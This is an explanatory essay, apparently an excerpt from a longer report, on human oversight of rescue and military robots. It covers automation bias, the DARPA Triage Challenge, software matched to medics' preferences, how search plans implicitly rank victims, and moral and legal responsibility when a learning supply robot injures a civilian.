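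A low score doesn't prove automation bias either. Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a simplified weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person makes the final decision on every shot. They assume the person is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. Even this person's score drops below 0.2 if the machine is more than twice as good at telling targets from non-targets, because a sensible person mostly follows a much better machine. The score rises again if the person and the machine's designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worst, because the person then has a reason to overrule the machine.

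This model ignores time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so its results are the same whether the weapon waits for a person's approval or fires unless the person stops it. The difference could be large for someone supervising several robots. A robot that needs approval will wait until the supervisor is free, while one that proceeds unless stopped may have reached the village by then.

The measure is still useful as a warning. If a supervisor scores close to zero over hundreds of decisions, the human check has almost no effect, and an army or rescue service shouldn't present it to the public as a safeguard. To tell whether a supervisor with a higher score is helping, the organization needs to know which advice was wrong.

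One way to test supervisors in training is to plant mistakes in the software's advice and count how many each supervisor catches and how many good recommendations they reject. EU law will require the overseers of high-risk systems to be able to guard against automation bias, and this test would show whether they do. It could also help set the number of robots per supervisor. If a supervisor catches four out of five planted mistakes while running two robots but only one out of five while running six, six is too many for that person, even if the fan-out formula allows it.

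## May a rescue robot decide whom to help first?

Machines now do parts of triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. They find people, estimate their pulse and breathing from a distance, and suggest whom a medic should see first. Medics still examine and treat the patients. A drone also affects who gets help in time when it searches one street before another, even if its designers never meant it to rank anyone.

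### How triage works

Many emergency services in the United States use a method called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which sorts people into four colour-coded groups. A responder first asks everyone who can walk to move to one place. These people get green tags, for minor injuries. The responder then checks everyone else's breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple command. A person who breathes more than 30 times a minute, has no pulse at the wrist or can't follow the command gets a red tag and needs treatment immediately. Anyone who passes these checks gets a yellow tag and can wait a little.

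If a patient isn't breathing, the responder tilts the patient's head back to open the airway. If breathing starts, the patient gets a red tag. Otherwise, the patient gets a black tag and the responder moves on.

The checks are crude because they have to be fast. Even at 30 seconds per person, one medic would need 27 minutes to check 54 people, not counting walking time. Someone bleeding from a major artery can die in about five minutes. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* adds that today's methods can't reliably predict who needs life-saving care first.

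Machines can do some of these checks. A drone can see who is walking. A camera can detect breathing from chest movement, and a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour as blood flows. A loudspeaker can play a request to raise a hand. But a robot without a capable arm can't tilt anyone's head back, so it can't tell a dead person from one who would breathe again if somebody opened the airway. If it reports both as dead and the medics skip them, the second person dies because of the report. The software should report "not breathing" and leave the black tag to someone who can touch the patient.

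### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA has run a three-year competition to develop such machines. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), robots would first survey the scene and identify the casualties whom medics should examine urgently. After medics had treated these casualties, sensors attached to the remaining patients would help predict who would need a life-saving procedure. The rules describe the robots' output as decision support for military and civilian disasters.

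The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out four tests of the machines by themselves:

| Test | What the machines had to do | How they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Find as many casualties as possible in 15 minutes | More points for earlier finds, fewer for false alarms |
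| Rapid triage | Pick out the severely injured within 5 minutes, with everyone's position given | More points for speed, fewer for wrong assessments |
| Trauma assessment | Report the type and place of each injury, how alert the person was, and how urgently they needed evacuation | Share of correct answers |
| Vital signs | Estimate heart and breathing rates from a distance | Share of correct answers |

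Teams that passed at full autonomy could enter a second exercise, in which the machines worked with medics. Half of the score in this exercise depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, 30% on evacuation decisions, and 20% on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated before they "died". Teams got 15 bonus points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time.

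*DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes a contest scenario in which a tornado had just struck an open-air market. The 54 simulated casualties were in cellars and collapsed buildings, slumped in cars, or wandering around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won with drones it had built and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

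DARPA awarded RoboScout $1.5 million for saving the most lives in the exercise with medics, and gave the runner-up, DART, $500,000. DART had won the tests of finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout had won only the vital signs test. One final isn't enough to explain why the exercise and the tests favored different systems, but it is a good reason not to choose a triage system by its test scores alone.

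Performance also depends on the conditions. According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, DART scored 536 in the 2025 event on a course named after the C-130 transport aircraft, far ahead of everyone else, but scored 192 and came fourth on the night course.

The final compared robot teams with one another, so it didn't measure how many more people survive with the robots than with the same medics and no robots. A fire chief would need to know that before buying any. The scoring also treats every missed casualty alike, although some kinds of people may be easier to miss. Gaus, a RoboScout engineer quoted in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, says that robots miss cases unlike those in their training data, such as someone half-buried, whom a human would recognise. People under debris are often among the worst hurt, so robots could miss those who most need to be found.

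A separate competition covered the later stage, using patient data from trauma centres. In 2025 the leading team, MSAI, scored almost as well with vital signs alone (25.53) as with extensive health records (25.87). This is encouraging for disasters, where nobody has those records. In 2026 the $1 million prize also covered allocating resources, which is closer to choosing between patients than predicting each patient's needs is. RoboScout's researchers also expect that future systems could make complex decisions based on both injuries and available medical resources, according to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*.

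### How a search plan chooses between victims

A machine can affect who survives long before it assesses anyone's injuries. Suppose that after an earthquake a drone has 60 minutes of flying time left before dark. The city centre, where it is based, has six blocks with about five people trapped in each. A hillside district has two blocks with about three in each. Searching a block takes 10 minutes and finds everyone there, and the round trip to the hillside takes another 10.

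A route planner that maximises the expected number of finds will send the drone to all six central blocks, where it finds 30 people, and never to the hillside. The six people on the hillside live far apart and a long way from the base, so each takes longer to find, and the planner leaves them out without anyone having instructed it to.

Now suppose the centre is full of students, and being found today instead of tomorrow raises a student's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The people on the hillside are mostly old, and being found today raises their chance by 40 points.

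| Plan | People found today | Extra lives saved, on average | Chance of being found today, centre | Chance of being found today, hillside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six central blocks | 30 | 3.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Both hillside blocks, then three central ones | 21 | 3.9 | 50% | 100% |
| Draw lots, with one chance in three of the first plan and two in three of the second | 24 | 3.6 | 67% | 67% |

The second plan finds nine fewer people but saves about one more life. The lottery gives everyone the same chance, but it saves fewer lives than the second plan and finds fewer people than the first. A search leader could reasonably defend any of the three. The problem comes when an engineer has already made the choice by writing "maximise finds" in the software, and the search leader doesn't know there was a choice.

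The answer also depends on figures that planners will rarely know accurately. If early rescue raised the hillside residents' chances of survival by less than 25 percentage points, the first plan would save more lives as well as find more people. Even a rough estimate requires data on where old or ill people live, and someone who watched the drone's route might be able to infer those locations.

The roboticist Martim Brandão and colleagues described a similar case in 2020, with a drone based in a city centre where many students lived. The Triage Challenge's first test could likewise encourage teams to search the densest cluster of casualties first, because they earn more points for an early find, whoever the casualty is.

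### Do medics trust software that chooses as they would?

Experienced medics sometimes disagree about whom to treat first even when they have the same information. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment to study software for such decisions, which have no agreed right answer. The programme measures how closely a system's choices match those of a particular person, and whether that person is then more willing to let it decide.

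McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present an evaluation based on four attributes:

- merit focus, or how much someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened;
- affiliation focus, or how much someone favours patients close to their own military unit;
- personal safety, or how much someone protects themselves when triage becomes dangerous;
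- search or stay, or how readily someone leaves current patients to look for more.

Kitware, which built some of the software, explains how it works in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. The software then uses simple arithmetic to select the option whose rating is closest to the person's score.

For example, suppose an attacker and a bystander have equally bad injuries, and the medic scores 0.2 out of 1 for merit focus. The model might give a rating of 0.9 to treating the bystander first because the attacker is to blame, and 0.1 to treating whoever is nearer. The software would then treat whoever is nearer, because 0.1 is closer than 0.9 to the medic's score. If the medic scored 0.8, it would treat the bystander first.

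Some tests use choices that are fairly easy to classify. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. The scenarios were meant to make the link between each answer and its attribute obvious to people. A model can do well on such questions without being able to work out what a fair medic would do at a confusing scene.

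McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64 of them. Most of the recruits were combat medics, and the others included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants. Participants first made triage decisions that measured their attributes. They then saw decisions by software set to match them, software set to differ from them, and a baseline version with neither setting, and rated how much they trusted each.

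Participants trusted software more when its choices resembled theirs, but the relationship was modest. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Squaring these figures suggests that similarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect looked much larger when participants had to choose which system to delegate to, as they picked the matched version over the baseline 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

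The two findings are compatible because a small difference in trust can determine most choices between two options if people have no other reason to prefer one. But outside the experiment a medic could also refuse to delegate to either, and the 85% figure is little evidence of how often that would happen.

The attributes seem to reflect real differences in how people make decisions. McVay and colleagues found that participants' scores predicted their behavior in a more open-ended virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated people and whom they evacuated. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on medical triage, supports the link with trust.

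A decision that matches a medic's preference can still be wrong, though. In war, medics may put one patient before another only for medical reasons, even if one of them is an enemy. A medic who favours their own unit may well trust software that does the same, and then both would be breaking the rule. Copying a medic's preference makes more sense for deciding when to leave a patient and search for others, because reasonable medics can differ about that. But an army would do better to measure preferences about merit and affiliation so it can keep them out of the software.

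Copying the same software to many robots also spreads any bias in it. A medic who favors their own unit affects only the patients they reach, while the same preference in the software of twenty robots affects everyone those robots find.

British researchers have run a similar trial. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, participants reviewed the choices of a "lead medic" without being told until afterwards that it was an AI system. The system was set either to match their preferences or to depart from them. DARPA also planned a blinded comparison that would include a human decision-maker, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Hiding the source is a good way to isolate the effect of the choices, but medics in the field would know that they were handing patients to a machine. That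 knowledge could matter more than whether the machine's choices resembled their own.

Members of the public have mixed views. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* found that people were more likely to describe autonomous technology than human decision-makers as free of bias. But *Who is more trustworthy?* found that users trusted a human triage doctor more than an AI one, though the difference was much smaller when the AI doctor seemed more human. That study concerned ordinary medical care, where patients have time to choose. Its finding is also a warning to designers, because a friendlier voice can raise trust in a system without improving its decisions.

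### What researchers have worried about

Research on the ethics of rescue robots is thin. A 2021 scoping review by Battistuzzi and colleagues started with 429 search results and ended with six papers, none of them from before 2008. The review looked only for peer-reviewed papers in English that used the terms "rescue robot" or "disaster robot", so it probably missed some relevant work on drones. It identified seven concerns:

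| Concern | Papers that discuss it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 4 | A robot reports some victims to rescuers before others |
| Privacy | 3 | Pictures of injured people reach outsiders |
| Responsibility | 3 | Nobody knows whether the operator or the manufacturer should answer for an accident |
| Safety | 3 | A robot fails to recognise a person and hits them |
| Replacement of workers | 2 | A robot takes over a firefighter's most dangerous tasks, but handles contact with victims worse |
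| False or excessive expectations | 1 | A team relies on a robot for a job it can't do |
| Trust | 1 | Rescuers avoid a robot because they can't predict what it will do |

The counts reflect what a handful of researchers chose to write about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often. Most of the papers relied on concepts, scenarios or simulations, and only two drew on research with stakeholders such as firefighters. In one, people worried that contact through a robot could make triage harder for medical staff. The other mentioned a fear that a robot's cameras would let outsiders watch and judge the rescuers.

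Later work has not filled the gap. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* (2023), also a conceptual paper, proposes an ethical framework for designing snake-shaped robots, which can enter very narrow spaces, and expresses doubt that current techniques for ethical decision-making are adequate for full autonomy. The In the Moment studies asked medics, mostly military ones, about invented cases. No published study appears to ask disaster survivors how they would feel about a machine ranking them or searching another district first.

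### Who should choose?

Some people would require a human to make every choice between victims. A medic can notice that a man is quiet because he is in shock, even if no camera picked it up. A medic also understands what it means to leave a victim without help, and can explain that choice to the family. Gaus's point about unusual cases and the robot's inability to open an airway both support this view.

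But nobody can make every choice when there are 54 casualties and a few medics. People would die while they waited for a decision. A supervisor who approved 54 recommendations in two minutes would satisfy the rule on paper without deciding much. The rule also applies too late, because the person can choose only among casualties the machine has already found, and may see them in the order it reports them. The search leader in the earthquake example could still choose between the plans before take-off, which would take a minute. A human decision of that kind is worth insisting on, but it only sets the rule the machine follows and leaves individual choices to the machine.

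This suggests that machines may rank casualties under rules the public could debate beforehand. START is already such a rule, and paramedics who follow it are not generally thought to have acted improperly. An emergency service could publish whether its drones aim to find the most people or save the most lives, what share of flying time remote districts get, and how the software breaks ties. People on the hillside could then object before the earthquake, when it might still help them. The EU's AI Act already classes triage software for emergency patients as high-risk, although the resulting duties don't apply yet.

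A fair rule can still produce unfair results if the machine measures some people less accurately than others. Camera-based pulse readings, for example, tend to be less reliable on darker skin, so two people with the same injury could get different priorities, and reading the published rule wouldn't reveal why. Rules also leave some cases undecided. START doesn't say which of two red-tag patients a lone medic should treat first, and a public debate about whether age should count might never reach agreement.

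These problems are serious, but they are easier to deal with than those of human triage, which also has hidden biases that are harder to test. A service can measure error rates for different groups, publish them along with the rule, and draw lots when the rule doesn't settle a case. Ranking under public rules therefore seems acceptable, provided that medics can depart from the ranking when they see something the machine missed, and that no machine can decide to give up on a patient.

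Robin Murphy has the opposite worry, that caution itself leads to deaths. In CRASAR's *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015), she compares fearing future AI to discovering penicillin and then holding endless committee meetings about bacteria that might become resistant in a century. She gives three reasons for using robots now.

Her first reason is speed. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, marine robots took four hours to check a fishing port so that it could reopen. Divers would have needed two weeks and weren't available until more than six months later, after the salmon season. After the 2014 mudslide at Oso in Washington State, drones took seven hours to produce data that would have taken two to four days to get from satellites. She also cites a 1977 rule of thumb that each phase of disaster recovery lasts ten times as long as the one before it. By that rule, saving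 one day in the initial response could save up to 1,000 days overall. She acknowledges that social scientists dispute the exact numbers, so the 1,000-day figure is weak evidence compared with the port and the mudslide.

One of her other reasons is that robots have already worked at dozens of disasters and won't improve until professionals buy and use them. Another is that robots can prevent disasters by inspecting structures such as ageing bridges, including the parts under water.

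The case for using robots to inspect and map is strong, and a service that didn't use a suitable drone during a flood would have to justify that decision. But the same case doesn't support letting the drone rank people, since none of Murphy's examples involves a choice between victims. A poor map of a mudslide can be corrected the next day, but a patient whom the software wrongly put last may be dead by then. Her point that robots improve through use is also harder to accept here, because the early mistakes would harm victims who couldn't consent to the risk.

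A service could get much of the benefit without that drawback by using robots to find people straight away and running the ranking software in the background while medics carry out triage as usual. Afterwards, doctors could compare the software's ranking with the medics' and with what happened to each patient. If the software would have sent help sooner to people who died waiting, the case for acting on its rankings would be much stronger, and Murphy's charge against those who refused would be hard to answer.

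## When a robot errs, is anyone morally responsible?

When a robot errs, someone is usually morally responsible, but often for a decision they made long before the harm. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether machines that learn create a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others worry that people will blame someone who had little control over what happened. Both worries apply in civilian emergencies as well as in war, though one version of the responsibility-gap argument depends on a principle about fighting justly.

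### A shortcut through a camp

Suppose an army's supply robot takes water and ammunition to the front every night, and its software learns as it works. After crossing a stretch of ground, the robot stores a picture of it and an estimate of how easy it was to cross. On later trips, it favors ground that looks like ground it crossed easily. It has learned that flat, trodden earth is quick to cross.

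One night a burnt-out truck blocks the road an autonomous robot is using. In the next field, forty families who fled the fighting put up tents two days ago. The lanes between the tents are flat, trodden earth, so the robot takes a shortcut through the camp, runs over the corner of a tent and crushes a man's leg. A company's engineers wrote the software, a lieutenant chose the road, and an operator was supervising this robot and five others. None of them had told the robot to leave the road or forbidden it from doing so.

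Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a Mars rover that learns about terrain in this way and then falls into a hole. Its operator didn't steer it there. Its programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on facts it had recorded on Mars, which were not in the original program. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
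2. A machine that learns during use can act in ways that nobody involved could control or foresee.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. So a machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches the same conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. He adds that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons if nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause. Matthias thinks that people won't give up learning machines, and that we therefore need a way to deal with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

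### How much must a person foresee?

Few people would reject the first premise outright. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and had no warning, she isn't to blame for the damage.

But the premise doesn't say how much detail a person must foresee. Nobody could have predicted that the robot would enter that field on that night, but it was much easier to predict that a robot free to choose its own route would eventually choose a bad one. If tests had shown that it leaves the planned road on one trip in 200, the chance of at least one such detour in 300 trips would be 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. An officer who knew this, and knew that displaced people were arriving in the area, could foresee the kind of accident that happened, which is normally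 enough for blame. Someone who fires a rifle into the air over a town is likewise to blame for the damage, even if they didn't know whose roof the bullet would hit.

### Did anyone have control?

The second premise has to hold for everyone involved, because one person with enough control and foresight would close the gap.

Sparrow gives two reasons why the engineers might not be to blame. The first is that if they warned the army that the robot might leave the road, the army accepted that risk by using it. This moves the blame to the army, so it doesn't create a gap in responsibility. The second is that an autonomous machine can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

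That comparison is less convincing for a supply robot. The engineers let it learn which ground was easy to cross, but they could still have confined it to within 20 metres of the road. Even if errors are unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error while in use, as Matthias argues, engineers can often limit where they happen. However, a confined robot might have had to wait behind the burnt-out truck while soldiers at the front ran short of ammunition. Whoever decides between those risks has some control over what happens to the people in the tents.

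The lieutenant's share of the blame depends on what he knew. If a patrol had reported the camp and he didn't check, he deserves a good deal of it. If the report never reached him, whoever failed to pass it on deserves more. The operator probably deserves the least, unless she ignored a clear warning.

In another version of the story, nobody is at fault. The engineers confine the robot to the strip and test it thoroughly on tents, and the army checks for new camps every afternoon. After dark, a family arrives and sleeps at the roadside under a tarpaulin that looks like bare ground on camera. The second premise now seems true, but the case also looks like an ordinary accident. Matthias accepts that such accidents already happen. He writes that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered rover in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines therefore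 create a serious new problem only if they make blameless harm much more common. Matthias expects them to, but his examples can't show how often such harm occurs.

Sparrow also allows for accidents. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and that description fits the supply robot poorly. His argument is about future machines with something like their own beliefs, desires and values, and the supply robot's learned preference for trodden earth falls far short of that. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised much the same questions as long-range artillery.

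### Blaming the robot

The third premise is the safest, at least for today's supply robots. Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can deserve blame, and that punishment requires suffering that could move us to sympathy or remorse. The army could erase a supply robot's memory or scrap it, but the robot would not suffer, so on Sparrow's account this would not be punishment.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Because their commanders don't fully control them either, he thinks it is hard to say who is responsible for what they do. But the comparison also supports holding the commander responsible. If a child with a rifle kills a villager, the child's poor judgement is a reason to put more blame on the officer who supplied the rifle. An officer who sends an unreliable robot past a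 camp is in a similar position, though he has done nothing as bad as recruiting a child.

### Four gaps

Even if someone deserves blame, other kinds of responsibility may be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and argue that Matthias and Sparrow concentrate on the first:

| Gap | What is missing | Does the camp accident open it? |
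|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Probably not, unless everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | Yes, if nobody can explain why the robot chose the camp |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to a forum that can question and judge it | Yes, if the company or the army keeps the records secret |
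| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Yes, before the robot even sets out |

The injured man may care about the second gap as much as the first. He could reasonably ask the lieutenant why the robot drove through his tent. If the answer lies in millions of numbers that the software adjusted over hundreds of trips, the lieutenant may not know, but he can still explain why he chose that road and why he used a robot that was free to leave it.

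The public accountability gap often has little to do with how hard the software is to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors in the United States who could not, or would not, explain mistakes in systems that some states used to allocate welfare benefits. A robot manufacturer might refuse to show a parliamentary committee how its navigation works. The army could prevent this by requiring access in the contract.

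The gap in active responsibility has two forms. People may not realise that they have a duty, as when the engineers and the lieutenant each expect the other to keep the robot away from homes. Or they may know their duty but lack the training or confidence to carry it out. For example, the operator might know she can't supervise six robots properly but be afraid to tell her superiors. The gap in active responsibility is the most useful one to look for, because an army can close it before anyone gets hurt.

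Any of these gaps can arise with a machine that doesn't learn. Large organisations have long had the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that no individual seems responsible for it. The robot could have entered the camp because of an old map and a fixed rule about obstacles, and the army might have found its entry just as hard to explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes the problem worse because more people are involved and the software is harder to understand. They also warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

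### Responsibility for accepting the risk

Whereas Matthias treats unpredictability as a possible excuse, Filler treats it as a reason for blame in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. The Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, published his chapter in May 2026. He argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. In his view, commanders shouldn't use a system in a setting where they can't reliably understand how it will behave. If they do, the chain of command is to blame for disregarding its duty to minimise harm.

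Filler writes mainly about lethal force, but his argument fits the camp well. The army chose a robot that learns in use, let it leave the road and had one person supervise six of them, and it could have chosen differently each time. Filler also distinguishes accountability from traceability, which is a record of how a system reached its output. The robot's log may show exactly when it turned into the camp, but the army still has to decide who should have prevented the turn.

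Sparrow considers the similar view that an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss. He replies that the more a machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for them.

That reply works against blaming the officer for the robot's choice, but not against blaming him for his own choice to send it. Suppose two lieutenants send identical robots past identical camps, with the same warnings, and one robot crushes a man's leg while the other touches no one. Both lieutenants took the same risk, so on this view both deserve the same blame, although only one is likely to face an inquiry. Many people would feel that the first is more to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It arises just as much with drunk drivers, so it isn't a reason to think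 that robots are special.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the risk was worth taking. Filler accepts that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if AI could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians or protected friendly forces. Suppose the learning robot injures half as many villagers as the crewed trucks it replaced, and no safer option is available. A commander who understands the robot's faults and limits them as far as possible has done nothing wrong by using it, but it may still injure someone.

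Filler's principle is that responsibility follows authority. He gives the example of a navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep at the time. She deserves blame if she trained her crew badly, but if she trained them well, the navy is holding her accountable for something that wasn't her fault. His principle therefore does more to ensure that somebody answers for the harm than to show that somebody deserves blame for it.

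Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does, even without having caused it. This would give the injured man someone to approach, and it might make a general ask harder questions before signing. But signing can't make an innocent person guilty, and if the lieutenant hid the report about the camp, he is still to blame.

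Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society can accept some gaps in blame, as it does when a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They require the risk to be as low as the technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for AI the way engineers do for bridges. The objection applies to the camp, since it is far from obvious how many kinds of tent an army should test its robot on. But the objection is a reason to develop standards, and doesn't show that the gap is permanent.

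### The nearest person takes the blame

After a real accident, the army may find someone to blame very quickly. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studies several well-known accidents with complex automated systems and how the media covered them. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises her argument as saying that the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame, while the technology keeps its good reputation.

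One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve closed, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They made mistakes, but a better indicator would have made the main one much less likely.

After the camp accident, investigators might find that the operator's screen displayed "route changed" nine seconds before the robot hit the tent. They could truthfully report that she failed to intervene. But if she divided her attention equally among six robots, she would have watched this one for only ten seconds in every minute. If the army disciplines her and changes nothing else, the software will still steer robots toward trodden earth and her replacement will still have six robots to watch.

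Elish's moral crumple zone, where someone receives more blame than they deserve, is compatible with a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves the blame. An army that tries to close the gap by naming an operator as the responsible person can create a crumple zone if it doesn't give her the time or the means to intervene. Filler describes how senior leaders can create the same danger by pleading that they didn't know enough about a system and leaving their subordinates to answer for it. Case studies like Elish's can establish that people are blamed unfairly in this way, but not how often.

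### How people assign blame in experiments

In two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how people judge humans and robots. In the scenario, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four people. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) reviews research in which participants expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to switch a train, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. According to the paper, people blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice.

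Later experiments partly support this pattern. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) compared participants in Japan and the United States in two experiments and found parallel judgements of blame. But the 2023 review describes an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the type of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the decision was. Both results can be right, because people can agree that an act was wrong and still disagree about how much blame the agent deserves.

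*AI in the Sky* used a military dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to either launch a missile at terrorists, which might kill a child, or cancel the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. More than 80% of the participants included in the comparison said the agent should launch, whichever agent it was. They blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for both. This is probably because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify launching, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

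These dilemmas involve a deliberate choice between known outcomes, whereas the camp robot didn't recognise that there was a choice. Road accidents are a closer comparison, but the findings on them conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another, people judged the automated crash more harshly, blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

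Kneer and Christen tested a version of Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI system called EMEX2 in the other half. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7. The table gives the effect of replacing the human pilot with the AI system, in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

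| Country | Pilot's responsibility | General's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 lower | 0.58 higher |
| Japan | 0.80 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Germany | 1.22 lower | 0.73 higher |

These participants mostly did not balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, though Sparrow had written that people typically do. In the United States and Germany, they rated EMEX2's responsibility above the middle of the scale on average, and in Japan their average was not clearly different from the middle. The average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and general together hardly changed when the machine replaced the human. This fits the philosopher John Danaher's prediction of a "retribution gap", in which people still want to blame someone when nobody deserves it, and may choose a scapegoat.

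Participants in the experiment held the general more responsible for sending the AI system than for sending the human pilot, but still less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. Much of the remaining blame went to EMEX2. This suggests that if an inquiry into the camp accident also put part of the blame on the robot, the people who chose its settings could receive too little. The experiment doesn't test whether people would blame a junior operator unfairly, because its story has no operator and describes a war crime instead of an accident.

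## Who answers in law for harm done by a military supply robot?

When a military supply robot injures someone by accident, the state that owns it is the party most likely to owe compensation. Whether the victim can collect depends on who they are and where it happened. Under American law, a motorist hit in Texas can sue the government, a villager hit abroad can only apply to the military for a payment, and a soldier usually must rely on disability benefits. Commanders and operators may lose their posts, but they rarely pay damages or go to prison.

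| Who | What they may face | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A claim by another state, or a lawsuit by the victim | Immunity from many lawsuits, especially over war |
| The commander | Criminal charges or military discipline | Most war crimes require intent, and the commander's own service decides on discipline |
| The operator | Criminal charges or military discipline | As for the commander, and US law also shields both from damages claims |
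| The manufacturer | A lawsuit over negligence or a defective product | The defence that the military ordered the feature that caused the harm |

### Why a war crimes charge rarely fits

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court normally punishes only people who act with intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A lieutenant who sends a driverless truck through a village, aware of a small chance that it will hit someone, does neither. Some courts have accepted less than intent, as when the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* (2003) that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But that crime still requires an attack, and delivering supplies is not an attack. An army can break the law by failing to take constant care to spare civilians,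 even if no one has committed a war crime.

Command responsibility under Article 28 covers only crimes that a military commander's forces commit. The commander can be liable if they should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent them, a standard close to negligence. A robot can't commit a war crime because it can't form an intention, and if its operator made an honest mistake, the commander has no human crime to answer for either. The doctrine would apply if an operator deliberately drove a truck at villagers and the commander ignored reports of it.

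Lawyers have mostly argued about this gap over weapons. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warns that with a truly autonomous weapon there may often be nobody with the intent criminal law requires. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, provided commanders have predictable systems, proper training and good discipline. For supply robots, West's argument is stronger for state responsibility than for command responsibility, because training helps a commander prevent accidents but doesn't make an accident a crime.

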